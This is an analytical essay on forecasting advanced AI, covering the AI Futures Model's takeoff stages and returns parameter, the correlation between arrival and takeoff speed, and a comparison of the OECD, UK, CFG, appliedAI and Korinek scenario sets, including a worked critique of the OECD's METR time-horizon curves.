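The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The original version combined an extension of METR's time-horizon trend with a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would need. It used these to set the effective compute that the milestone requires, then simulated when a company would have that much. A straight extension of the trend would not account for a possible slowdown in the growth of chips, money and staff, or for AI already speeding up some AI research. It would also miss any upward bend in the trend itself, which may occur because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length no longer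 has a finite time horizon.

The horizon was the hardest number to choose. Daniel Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether an AI that succeeds at 80% of month-long tasks would be enough, or whether the tasks should be closer to 100 years long. In August 2026 the project added two other ways to locate the milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

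An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simple version of the new method extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, and much of the evidence comes from AI companies' own employees, but uplift has a much clearer connection to the milestone.

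An Automated Coder can build any experiment a researcher asks for, but it may lack the judgement to pick the experiments worth running. The second stage covers this judgement, called research taste, which includes choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. This stage can be short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, or if its taste improves quickly. Better coding helps less and less, because the company soon has more experiments ready than it has the computing power to run.

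In the third stage, AI does all the research on its own successors. An AI with better research taste gets more progress from each experiment, and some of that progress further improves its taste. In some simulations, this feedback loop leads from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, the loop weakens, and the company needs many more chips to reach superintelligence.

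The later stages deserve less confidence than the first. Kokotajlo trusted the model less for takeoff speeds than for arrival times, and didn't expect much new evidence about takeoff during 2026. The model tracks ability at AI research and converts it only very roughly into general ability. That conversion matters a great deal to anyone using the model's takeoff forecast to estimate when AI could replace lawyers or run a factory.

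### Why software doublings get shorter or longer

Whether the third stage accelerates or slows down depends on two opposing effects. Better AI gets more research done per month, but researchers use up the easier ideas, so each further improvement takes more work. The returns parameter, *r*, measures this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

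Imagine that AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the research done each month. Each new doubling then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, while the research goes twice as fast. The length of each doubling, as a fraction of the previous one, is

*b* = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

The doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1, which puts *b* below 1, and longer if *r* is below 1. The table shows five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, assuming the first takes 12 months.

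| *r* | *b* | Length of each doubling in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 0.79 | 1.2 | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7, 24.9 | 89 months |

In the top row, even an unlimited number of doublings would take only about 41 months. In reality, some limit on what software can do would stop the process first, but this finite total explains why small differences in *r* have such large effects. The five doublings take nearly three years in the top row and more than seven in the bottom one.

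The older model behind *AI 2027* used values of *r* between 1.56 and 2.77, which makes each doubling 64% to 78% as long as the one before. Davidson's 2023 Open Philanthropy report had a lower estimate of 1.25, based on a rough fit to past software progress, which would make each doubling 87% as long in this formula. The median in the AI Futures Model is close to the bottom row of the table, and each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. The uncertainty is wide, since doublings get shorter in 38% of the model's simulations, and in 17% of the simulations they shorten at least as sharply as in the older model.

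These figures aren't fully comparable. The newer *b* covers only improvements in research taste, while the full model also includes new chips and some continuing gains from better coding, so takeoff is faster in the newer model at the same *b*. The median became less aggressive mainly because the AI Futures Project made a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how fast AI had passed through the range of human performance on other measures.

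Davidson and Houlden studied the same feedback loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for Forethought in 2025. A software intelligence explosion is ever-faster AI improvement without additional chips. They worked mainly from trends in the falling amount of computing power AI needs for the same performance, then adjusted the result upwards because better software also makes new abilities possible. They expressed the gains as an increase in the number of researchers working in parallel.

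The AI Futures Project considers research taste more natural to measure than a number of extra workers, and expects it to drive any such explosion. Efficiency trends have a longer record, but human researchers produced nearly all of it, and it doesn't directly show how well AI will choose experiments. Kokotajlo thought that, for now, disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the value of any one parameter.

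### The August 2026 changes

The numerical example assumes that researchers can use each improvement immediately. In practice, a company usually has to train a new model before it benefits from a better training method. In the top row of the table, the next doubling would take about two months. If a training run takes three months, the AI doing the research can't improve that often, even if it finds better methods sooner. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to simulate these training runs explicitly, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely in its simulations.

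Other changes had the opposite effect. After seeing results from a forthcoming test of research taste, co-author Eli Lifland raised the estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves and how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does. The model still leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, so two of the forecasters corrected for this by hand.

Lifland made takeoff faster than the model predicts, mainly to allow for automated hardware research, hardware production and wider economic automation. Another forecaster put a maximum on the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. A simulated takeoff of eight years has a 25% chance of being cut to two years, a 25% chance of being cut to five, and a 50% chance of staying at eight. The same forecaster worried about unmodelled delays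 and gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum.

Hardware automation mostly affects the slow end of the forecast, because new factories take time to build. Capping takeoff length at two years or more can't change a takeoff that would have lasted eight months. Similarly, Lifland's December 2025 adjustments raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, but the chance of doing so within one year only from 26% to 30%.

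All these forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They don't include the chance that governments slow it down, so an author can't use them to judge how likely the decade-long delay in *AI 2040* is.

### Whether early arrival goes with fast takeoff

A two-by-two grid of arrival date and takeoff speed doesn't show how likely each combination is. If arrival and takeoff have common causes, some combinations may be much more likely than others.

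In an Open Philanthropy report, Davidson argues that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. If AGI is relatively easy to build, the gap between 20% and 100% automation can't be very large, because it can't exceed the total distance still to cover. Companies would also reach 20% automation while their largest training runs still used a small share of the world's AI chips, so they could speed up by using a larger share. Davidson ran simulations with two sets of assumptions about the computing power AGI requires. When the median requirement was about 100,000 times lower, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. Those dates are now more than three years old, but the link between early arrival and fast takeoff doesn't depend on their being right.

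The AI Futures Model produces the same pattern. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten more sharply than in the older model, about twice the share in all simulations. This is partly because AI that greatly speeds up research before this milestone tends to do so afterwards. But the model also has a built-in correlation between the speeds at which coding and research taste improve, so the pattern is partly an assumption and shouldn't count as independent support for Davidson's result.

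Davidson also described how the relationship can reverse, so that earlier AGI comes with a slower takeoff. This happens when the computing power needed for AGI is held fixed and only the amount needed for 20% automation varies. If 20% automation needs much less than AGI, useful AI appears early and has longer to help build its successors, so AGI arrives sooner but after a longer takeoff. If it needs nearly as much, researchers get little help from AI until the end, so AGI arrives later and the takeoff is short. The overall correlation therefore depends on whether people are more uncertain about how hard AGI is, which links early arrival to fast takeoff, or about how useful the AI before it will be, which links early arrival to slow takeoff. In Davidson's simulations, the difficulty of AGI affected takeoff speed most.

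Kokotajlo had a different reason to doubt that a late arrival means a slow takeoff. If the Automated Coder takes decades to arrive, the world will have accumulated vast computing power by then. The first methods to reach the milestone would probably use that power inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for quick improvement. Takeoff could then be extremely fast. The speed would depend on how much research still needs slow experiments or new training runs, which extra chips only partly speed up.

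The choice of measure can also create a correlation between arrival date and takeoff speed. On Christiano's test, an early superintelligence will usually count as a fast takeoff, because weaker systems won't have had four years to double the world economy. On a capability measure, the same events could count as a slow takeoff. Anyone comparing correlations from different sources should therefore check which measures they use.

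Correlation between arrival date and takeoff speed changes the probability of each cell in the grid. If each variable is split at its median and the two are independent, every cell has a 25% chance. If two thirds of early arrivals have fast takeoffs, the early-fast and late-slow cells have about a 33% chance each, and the other two have about 17% each. An author with room for only two scenarios might reasonably pick the two more likely cells, but would then leave out a third of the probability.

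The omitted cells also contain the futures most likely to surprise planners. A government that prepares only for early-fast and late-slow futures could conclude, if nothing dramatic has happened by 2035, that it will have plenty of time after the Automated Coder arrives. In the late and fast case, it would then have wasted the only years it had to prepare. The early and slow case is close to what *AI 2040* recommends, and governments could make it more likely by choosing to slow development, so its low probability on purely technical grounds is a poor reason to leave it out.

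The technical argument against that cell is still useful. Davidson found it hard to combine enormous economic effects from pre-AGI systems, modest requirements for AGI and a gap of decades between those systems and AGI. Such profitable systems would attract investment and speed up research, which would close the gap. Anyone who writes an early and slow scenario should explain what prevents this, whether regulation, a chip shortage or a problem that more money doesn't solve.

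### One speed axis or separate questions

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses the speed axis of CFG's chart to compare five long narratives. But "slow" on that axis can mean that AI reaches an advanced level late, improves gradually once there, or both. The Plateau, one of the five, shows the problem. In its first two years, a shortage of good data holds back general-purpose agents, and investors lose interest. In 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with five times more computing power than any public model has used.

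In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, and funding collapses. In the other, the attempt works, and agents can operate reliably for much longer. A rival matches the breakthrough four months later, and by December people outside the companies have removed the safeguards from a downloadable version. Both endings are at the same point on the speed axis, although one is a plateau and the other a late, sudden improvement. Readers have to look in the text to find out how much warning a government would get.

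An end-year set such as Hobbs and colleagues' also merges when AI arrives with how fast it then improves, since AI could reach a given level by 2030 by starting early and improving steadily or by starting late and improving rapidly.

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) treats AI's capability and generality, its takeoff speed, and the time until high-level machine intelligence as separate dimensions. These are three of the framework's 14 dimensions, each of which has three or four possible conditions. Capability ranges from roughly the level of current systems to general AI that matches or surpasses people. Takeoff may be slow, moderate but uncontrolled, moderate and controlled, or fast. High-level AI may be less than 20 years away, much more distant, or somewhere in between. These three dimensions alone give 4 × 4 ×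 3 = 48 combinations, and all 14 give more than 15 million.

Nobody could judge that many scenarios, so the researchers asked experts to rate only the likelihood and impact of each separate condition. In the request for participants, *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian planned to average the ratings and combine them for pairs of conditions, such as a fast takeoff and the current approach to AI. After the usual consistency check, a clustering algorithm would group the remaining pairs into classes of scenario. This keeps unusual combinations, including a late arrival with a fast takeoff, from being discarded before anyone examines them.

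The survey asked separate questions, but their definitions overlapped. In the accompanying *Definitions for Conditions*, the highest level of capability already includes AI that improves itself into superintelligence, which the text calls the standard hard-takeoff scenario. The definition of slow takeoff includes a high chance of an "AI winter", a period of reduced investment, which also appears under the lowest capability level. An expert who expected AGI followed by gradual improvement would have had trouble answering. The description of a wait of more than 50 years also has high-level AI arriving before 2040, which looks like a copying error.

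Rating conditions one at a time also doesn't show how strongly they depend on one another, which Kilian and colleagues wanted to examine. If an expert gives fast takeoff a 30% chance and arrival within 20 years a 50% chance, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0 to 30%. The consistency check removes impossible pairs but doesn't distinguish likely pairs from unlikely ones. To measure the dependence, researchers would have to ask experts how likely a fast takeoff is if high-level AI arrives by 2030, and then ask again for 2050.

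## Choosing which fast, slow and plateau branches to include

Separating arrival from takeoff produces more combinations than anyone can write up, so scenario writers have to drop most of them. Their choice matters because readers given three branches may take them for the full range of possible outcomes, and the middle one for a forecast.

The OECD, UK, CFG and appliedAI Institute sets include different combinations of fast, slow and plateau branches. The appliedAI Institute's set, *Preparing for the Age of AI*, is a German publication that its authors keep updating. Its three projections for the 36 months from 2026 to 2029 differ only in how fast the technology improves. The table compares these four sets with the economist Anton Korinek's three scenarios.

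| Set | Period | Branches, slowest first | AI in the slowest branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | To 2030 | Stalls; slows; continues; accelerates | Much like the AI of 2025 |
| Government Office for Science (UK) | To 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Slowed (two scenarios); continued (two); taken off (one) | Substantially better than the AI of 2026 |
| CFG | To 2029 in the Plateau scenario | Five scenarios, from Plateau to Take-off, with two endings each | Useful in narrow applications, without general intelligence |
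| appliedAI Institute | 36 months, to 2029 | Plateau; continued pace; accelerated pace | Marginally better than today's best models |
| Korinek | At least 20 years | Business as usual; AGI in about 20 years; AGI in about five years | Business as usual, with no date for AGI |

The slow branches differ a good deal, and the UK set has no equivalent of the OECD's stalled class. In the two slow UK scenarios, AI writes nearly all code and works as well as a competent human assistant on well-scoped tasks, which is close to the OECD's description of slowed progress. Slow Burn therefore can't show an official what happens if AI stops improving, because in that scenario AI still improves, but less than expected.

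appliedAI Institute left a different gap. Capabilities barely improve in its plateau and improve at roughly the recent pace in its next branch, so a marked slowdown has no branch of its own.

The fast branches also differ in how capable AI becomes. In the OECD's accelerated class, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, and in the UK's Take-Off it outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the German projection, also called Take-Off, very powerful systems are only a possibility within the 36 months, so the probability given to that projection is not the probability of human-level AI by 2029.

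CFG considers futures without disruption unlikely, because today's AI could change work and cultural institutions simply by spreading. Its Plateau scenario is therefore far from business as usual. In one ending, ransomware attacks overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

### How authors choose their branches

Hobbs and colleagues tried to cover the plausible range. They listed reasons for and against each class and gave each a historical precedent:

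- Progress stalls: passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots.
- Progress slows: scientists discovered antibiotics rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, and more slowly once they had exhausted the easy finds.
- Progress continues: computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades.
- Progress accelerates: the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020, as new methods replaced old ones.

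Every one of these curves has occurred in some technology, but the precedents can't show which one AI will follow. The case for the stalled class is the weakest. The OECD team kept it because they couldn't rule it out, but they thought that some useful algorithmic advances were likely before 2030 and that even disappointing returns from larger models would probably bring some improvement.

Covering the plausible range keeps planners from overlooking a future just because it has gone out of fashion. The drawback is that a marginal branch gets the same prominence as a central one. When the OECD team asked experts what they expected by 2030, their answers matched the scenario classes in which progress slows or continues, although every expert thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

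The OECD, UK and German sets also define most of their branches by contrast with the present trend, which works only if everyone has the same trend in mind. But the time horizons in the Government Office for Science's introduction imply a doubling about every three months, while its evidence annex gives a doubling time of about seven months.

If the horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 1,400 hours four years later, or eight months of full-time work. If it doubles every three months, it reaches nearly 800,000 hours, or almost four centuries of full-time work. The second figure is not a literal forecast, and the UK team said that its scenarios don't simply extrapolate any one benchmark. But "progress continues" could describe either future unless an author says which trend is continuing.

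Authors also choose branches for what readers can learn from them. The UK team added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and CFG prioritized scenarios relevant to policymaking. This is sensible, but it means that the number of branches of each kind doesn't show how likely that kind is. Two of the five UK scenarios have slow progress, which doesn't mean that slow progress has a 40% chance.

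### One distribution, several scenarios

The AI Futures Project instead depicted the year its lead author considered most likely. That year can be far from the author's median, because forecasts of arrival dates are usually skewed. A milestone can't arrive in the past, but it could be many decades away.

Imagine a forecaster in January 2027 who thinks that TED-AI is as likely to arrive within eight years as after. A common way to describe such a belief is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If *m* is the median wait and *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

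mode = *m* × e^(−*σ*²) and mean = *m* × e^(*σ*²/2).

The mode is the peak of the distribution, and the mean is the probability-weighted average. The table uses *m* = 8 years and *σ* = 1.

| Point on the distribution | Wait in years | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2.2 | Early 2029 | 10% |
| Mode | 2.9 | Late 2029 | 16% |
| Median | 8 | January 2035 | 50% |
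| Mean | 13.2 | Early 2040 | 69% |
| 90th percentile | 28.8 | Late 2055 | 90% |

The same forecaster could honestly write a scenario in which TED-AI arrives in 2029, 2035 or 2040. The forecaster considers 2029 the most likely year, but thinks there is an 84% chance that TED-AI will arrive later. No single year has more than about an 8% chance.

The mean is the least useful of the three for choosing a scenario because remote possibilities affect it so much. Moving 2% of the probability 200 years later delays the mean by four years but changes nothing a present-day planner would care about. If there is any chance the milestone never arrives, the mean has no finite value.

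Real forecasts have this shape too. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and at least a tenth of the probability lay after 2050.

Writing a story step by step also tends to produce an early date. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious delay. An author who picks the most likely outcome at every step will write a story with no delays, although the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, so this bias could have affected it.

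An author could instead take several points from the distribution. In the example, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would give scenarios for 2029, 2035 and 2055, and readers would know that the forecaster saw only a 10% chance of arrival before 2029. None of the sets in the first table does this. Scott Alexander's description of *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario comes close, but he gave it after the team had chosen the date. Percentiles of the arrival date don't determine takeoff speed, so the author would still have to choose one for each scenario.

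### Giving probabilities or leaving them out

The Government Office for Science justifies using scenarios by distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty. It argues that people can quantify a risk by collecting data, but under deep uncertainty they don't even know the range of possible outcomes. Hobbs and colleagues had the more practical difficulty that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions.

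These are good reasons to distrust a precise probability, but weaker reasons to give none. A planner would want to treat a future with a 5% chance differently from one with a 50% chance, even though neither can be ruled out.

When a scenario set is published without probabilities, users supply their own. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the UK scenarios for health policy and used only the three with higher capability, in effect giving the two slow scenarios no weight. It treated advanced AI as a baseline assumption because it wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern such AI. That may have been reasonable, but the set had no probabilities to check the decision against. Another user might weight the OECD's four classes equally, which would give a stall a 25% chance.

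appliedAI Institute puts its plateau at 5%. In its August 2026 update, continued pace has a 50% chance and accelerated pace 45%. Its staff reach these figures by judgement after tracking four technical drivers: new AI architectures, the reliability of agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics.

The institute defends the 5% by pointing to progress on all four drivers and to more than $600 billion of investment in 2026. It also asserts that no serious AI researcher predicts stagnation. That claim is doubtful support, since some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted considered a halt plausible. The institute's own data provide better support. One of its markers for a plateau is that scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, stagnate below 50%, but it reports a best score of 84.6%.

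The institute uses the probabilities to sort 33 policy measures. It considers 20 of them, including better monitoring of AI progress, worth taking in any future. Another eight, such as defences against AI-run cyberattacks, are for either of the faster projections and are labelled 95%. The remaining five apply only to accelerated progress and are labelled 45%. One is preparing emergency sources of revenue in case automation reduces labour tax income.

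A rough probability is often enough for this kind of decision. If a preparation costs €10 million and would save €40 million, but only under accelerated progress, it pays off on average when accelerated progress has more than a 25% chance. A government can decide without knowing whether the probability is 40% or 50%, but it needs to know whether it is nearer 45% or 10%. A scenario set without probabilities doesn't help it judge that.

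The German figures also have problems. appliedAI Institute presents its projections as covering every possibility, so one of them must be the closest description of events. A marked slowdown would therefore count as either a plateau or continued pace, and the 5% depends heavily on where the line between them is drawn. The institute also lists events that would make it revise the figures, but it gives only the direction of each revision. For example, it would raise the 45% if several companies reported that AI writes most of their research code. It already cites reports that AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, so this condition may be close to met, but a reader can't tell how far the 45% should rise.

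The choice of experts also matters. The institute supports its 45% partly with the timelines of AI company leaders. But in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

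### What an end year hides

In the lognormal example, TED-AI has a 24% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 47% chance between 2031 and 2040, and a 29% chance later. A scenario set that stops in 2030 can depict only the first case. The other 76% of the probability falls in branches that end before TED-AI arrives, and those branches need not show how much longer it will take.

The OECD's slowed class includes futures in which TED-AI arrives decades apart. In two such futures, AI in 2030 can handle well-scoped jobs that take people a few days, with human review of important decisions. In the first, researchers solve continual learning soon afterwards and TED-AI arrives in 2035. In the second, they struggle with it for decades and TED-AI arrives in 2060. A student who begins a long professional training in 2030 would barely finish it before TED-AI arrives in the first future, but would have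 most of a career before it in the second. A government deciding whether to build a power station or reform pensions has a similar problem.

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their four trajectories could unfold over different periods. For example, progress could be rapid until 2027 and then stop. Some of their experts expected fairly slow progress to 2030 but thought AI would reach the level of the accelerated class in later decades. Others doubted that AI would match people even over decades. Both groups could choose the same OECD class for 2030, even though their disagreement about later decades matters for long-term planning.

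The German set ends even earlier, in 2029. Korinek's scenarios avoid the problem because they specify when AGI arrives, though they give less detail about any particular year before then. An end-year set could do something similar by splitting each slower branch in two, with one version close to a breakthrough in the end year and the other far from it. It would then have to include something an observer in 2030 could measure to tell the two versions apart.

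### Seven routes to the same decade

A set can also hold the date roughly constant and vary the cause. Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* describes seven ways in which transformative AI (TAI) could arrive by 2035. TAI here means AI that can change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The first five routes depend on whether developers can keep improving AI by training it with more computing power, and on what happens if they can't:

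- In Straight Path, more computing power is enough, and developers find quick fixes for problems such as a shortage of data.
- In Rising Tide, developers hit a serious bottleneck, such as the cost of computing power, but income from AI pays for enough expansion to overcome it.
- In New Spark, that isn't enough, but AI soon automates AI research and keeps progress going at its previous rate.
- In New Engine, the same thing happens with a stronger effect, so progress speeds up and can cover a much larger remaining distance.
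- In Dual Engine, more computing power keeps working and automated research adds to it.

In the other two routes, developers adopt a new approach to building AI that depends little on either mechanism.

Convergence Analysis argues that so many plausible routes should strengthen belief in early arrival. The argument works for someone who had overlooked some of those routes. Suppose a planner gives Straight Path and Dual Engine a combined 20% chance and has assumed that a bottleneck would rule out arrival by 2035. If the other routes have a 25% chance of succeeding after a bottleneck, the probability of arrival by 2035 rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 40%. Splitting a route the planner had already counted into three would not change the probability.

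The 25% also has to be the chance of success given that a bottleneck has occurred. A chip shortage, for example, could also hold back automated research, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments. The routes are therefore not fully independent.

Varying the cause is most useful for deciding what to monitor. A regulator who tracks the size of training runs might anticipate Straight Path years ahead. In New Spark and New Engine, progress falters before automated research revives it, so an assessment made during the slowdown could mistake it for a plateau. A government making that assessment in 2030 could conclude that it was in the OECD's stalled class when TAI was less than five years away.

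### Planning for a broad range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that a reasonable person's probabilities for when AI will transform the world should cover a wide range of dates. He thinks plans should take the whole range into account rather than assume an early or a late arrival. Well-informed people disagree about the date, and nobody has a good enough reason to dismiss most of them. Many of these people are also very uncertain individually, as Kokotajlo's distribution shows.

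Ord's median estimate is 2038 for the arrival of AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% range runs from three years to a century ahead.

Ord warns against two misuses of this uncertainty. A minister might pick whichever plausible date is most convenient, which is like ignoring a volcano because it probably won't erupt this year. Or the minister might wait for better evidence, which may not come until only crude emergency measures are possible.

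People often reply that early arrival deserves more weight than its probability alone would justify. If AI arrives soon, the relevant companies, officials and technology will be much like today's, so people can design measures to fit them. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and the danger may be greater, so each contribution could make more difference. Work aimed at an early arrival also tends to remain useful if AI comes late. A legal power to halt a training run would still help in 2040, but a programme that produces its first trained inspectors in 2034 would be no use in a 2029 crisis.

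In the lognormal example, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 24%. If work on that case does three times as much good as work on later arrivals, its share of the total weight rises to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.76), or about 49%, so later dates still have about half the weight.

Ord already accepts part of this reply. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but suspects that specialists in AI risk already concentrate on that possibility and may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. A book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first. Some slow projects also grow enormously. Ten years ago a few people were trying to establish AI governance as a field, and it now has hundreds of practitioners.

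Critics doubt that even specialists are preparing enough for the early arrival of advanced AI. They argue that much of the research on problems other than controlling AI would take too long to help if advanced AI came within a few years.

The leverage argument justifies giving early arrival more space in a scenario set than its probability warrants, but it doesn't justify leaving out late arrival. A late branch also needs to describe a different world. Ord points out that by 2035 there could be different leading AI companies, double-digit unemployment and a Chinese chip industry with 13 years' experience of working around export controls. Simply moving the AI milestones of *AI 2027* to 2035 would miss these possible changes.

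## Turning a branch into a capability curve

A branch called "progress continues" gives a direction but no numbers. To turn it into a curve, an author has to choose a measure of capability, a starting value, a growth rule and a stopping point. Hobbs and colleagues set out all four choices for the OECD scenarios in an annex, so readers can check that set more closely than most. The team treated the curves as illustrative and also relied on a literature review and expert interviews.

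Their measure is METR's time horizon, and their main example is software engineering. The starting value is GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes. (The annex gives 137 in a table and 217 in the text, probably because someone misread 2 hours 17 minutes.) The doubling time is seven months, and the four classes differ only in what happens to it:

- If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stays put.
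- If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- If progress continues, every doubling takes seven months.
- If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The team applied the same rules to six other kinds of task, with different starting values and doubling times.

### The formula

Let *T* be the length of the first doubling and *q* the ratio between each doubling and the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is

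*S* = *T* + *Tq* + *Tq*² + … + *Tq*^(*n*−1).

Multiplying by *q* and subtracting cancels everything except the first and last terms, so *S* − *qS* = *T* − *Tq*^*n*, and therefore

*S* = *T*(1 − *q*^*n*) / (1 − *q*).

If *q* is exactly 1, the sum is just *nT*. Solving for *n* gives the number of doublings after *t* months:

*n* = log(1 − *t*(1 − *q*)/*T*) / log *q*.

The table applies this from October 2025, when the OECD's evidence ends, to June 2030, 56 months later. A working day is 8 hours, a working month 167 hours and a working year 2,000 hours.

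| Class | *q* | Doublings by June 2030 | 50% horizon | Same horizon in working time | OECD's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | n/a | 1 | 4.6 hours | Just over half a day | 4 hours |
| Slows | 1.3 | 4.7 | 58 hours | 7 days | 2 days |
| Continues | 1 | 8 | 585 hours | 3.5 months | 24 days |
| Accelerates | 0.9 | 15.3 | About 90,000 hours | 45 years | More than 1 month |

The four curves start at the same point, but by the end the horizon in the accelerated class is about 150 times as long as in the continued class. The two classes are hard to tell apart over the first few doublings. The third doubling takes 5.7 months in the accelerated class and seven months in the continued class, a small difference given how uncertain each measurement is.

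The stalled curve is already too low for software ability. Its ceiling is 4.6 hours, but METR's figure for February 2026, the month the OECD published, was about 12 hours.

The seven-month doubling time is also a choice. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 196.5 days (about six and a half months) for the whole period since 2019, but only 130.8 days for models since 2023. At the faster rate, the continued class would reach a horizon of about nine working years by June 2030. The OECD team finished before METR published those figures.

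### A working month and a calendar month

The OECD's figures in the last column match the calculated horizons only if a day means 24 hours of work. In the continued class, 585 hours is 24 days of round-the-clock work, or 73 eight-hour working days.

METR times people while they work, so its horizons are in working time. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* projects the trend to one month, it counts a month as 167 hours, or about 10,000 minutes, because people can't work around the clock. The AI Futures Project uses the same convention in its April 2025 forecast, with a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year.

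Hobbs and colleagues stop every curve at one month because they assume that the horizon is no longer a useful indicator of capability beyond that. They set the cut-off at 43,830 minutes, which is a calendar month counted at 24 hours a day. That is as many hours as 4.4 working months, so the cut-off is about two doublings too high.

In the continued class, two doublings make a difference of 15 months. The horizon passes a working month in May 2029, close to METR's central estimate of mid-2029, and the OECD's cut-off of 43,830 minutes in August 2030. The error matters much more in the slowed class, where later doublings take longer. That curve passes a working month in 2033 but doesn't reach the OECD's cut-off until 2041.

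The mix-up also affects how well the numbers match the narratives. The OECD describes AI in the continued class as doing many digital tasks that take people about a month, but its curve gives three and a half months. A reader who takes "24 days" as working days would underestimate the curve by a factor of three.

### A curve that becomes infinite

If *q* is below 1, *q*^*n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and the total time stays below *T*/(1 − *q*). With *T* = 7 months and *q* = 0.9, this limit is 70 months. The horizon doubles infinitely many times within that period, so the OECD's accelerated curve becomes infinite in August 2031. One month earlier, the horizon already exceeds a billion working years.

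If an AI succeeded more than half the time on tasks of every length, METR's fitted curve would never cross 50%, and the AI would have no finite horizon, even though no physical quantity had become infinite. In the AXRP interview, Lifland argued that AI should eventually reach this point because it should become better than people at planning, noticing mistakes and changing course. Such an AI could still be slow or expensive, or fail 40% of the time.

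Lifland also had a reason to expect doublings to get shorter before then. Someone who can complete a 100-year project already has nearly all the skills needed for a 500-year project, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many new ones. Lifland found this argument hard to state formally. Lifland chose a value for *q* by judging how difficult various jumps in task length would be, without first checking what those judgements implied for the curve, and then giving some weight to how well the result fitted past data.

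This argument supports a curve that bends upward, but not the August 2031 date, which comes entirely from *T* and *q*. If GPT-5's horizon had been two minutes or two weeks, the curve would still become infinite in the same month. The formula also allows doublings to become shorter than any training run, with the fortieth taking about three and a half days.

An author can use such a curve until it nears its limit, but must then describe the AI in some other way. The OECD stops the curve at a month and describes human-level AI in words.

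### Testing the 10% figure

Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and also tested others. They found that the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each were 3% faster. With no acceleration, it could happen by 2037.

They don't say what horizon counts as reaching the scenario, but it can be inferred from the dates. If the doubling time stays at seven months, 2037 is about 20 doublings away. The same horizon fits the other dates.

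| Each doubling is shorter by | Time for 20 doublings | Date reached | OECD's date | When the curve becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 months | September 2027 | 2027 | September 2027 |
| 10% | 61 months | November 2030 | 2030 | August 2031 |
| 3% | 106 months | August 2034 | 2034 | 2045 |
| 0% | 140 months | June 2037 | 2037 | Never |

Twenty doublings from 137 minutes is a horizon of about 1,200 working years. That is nearly 12 doublings past the one-month cut-off, beyond which the OECD team thought the measure stopped being useful. The test therefore relies on a part of the curve that the rest of the annex leaves out. If the threshold were one month instead, the curve with no acceleration would reach it in 2030, not 2037.

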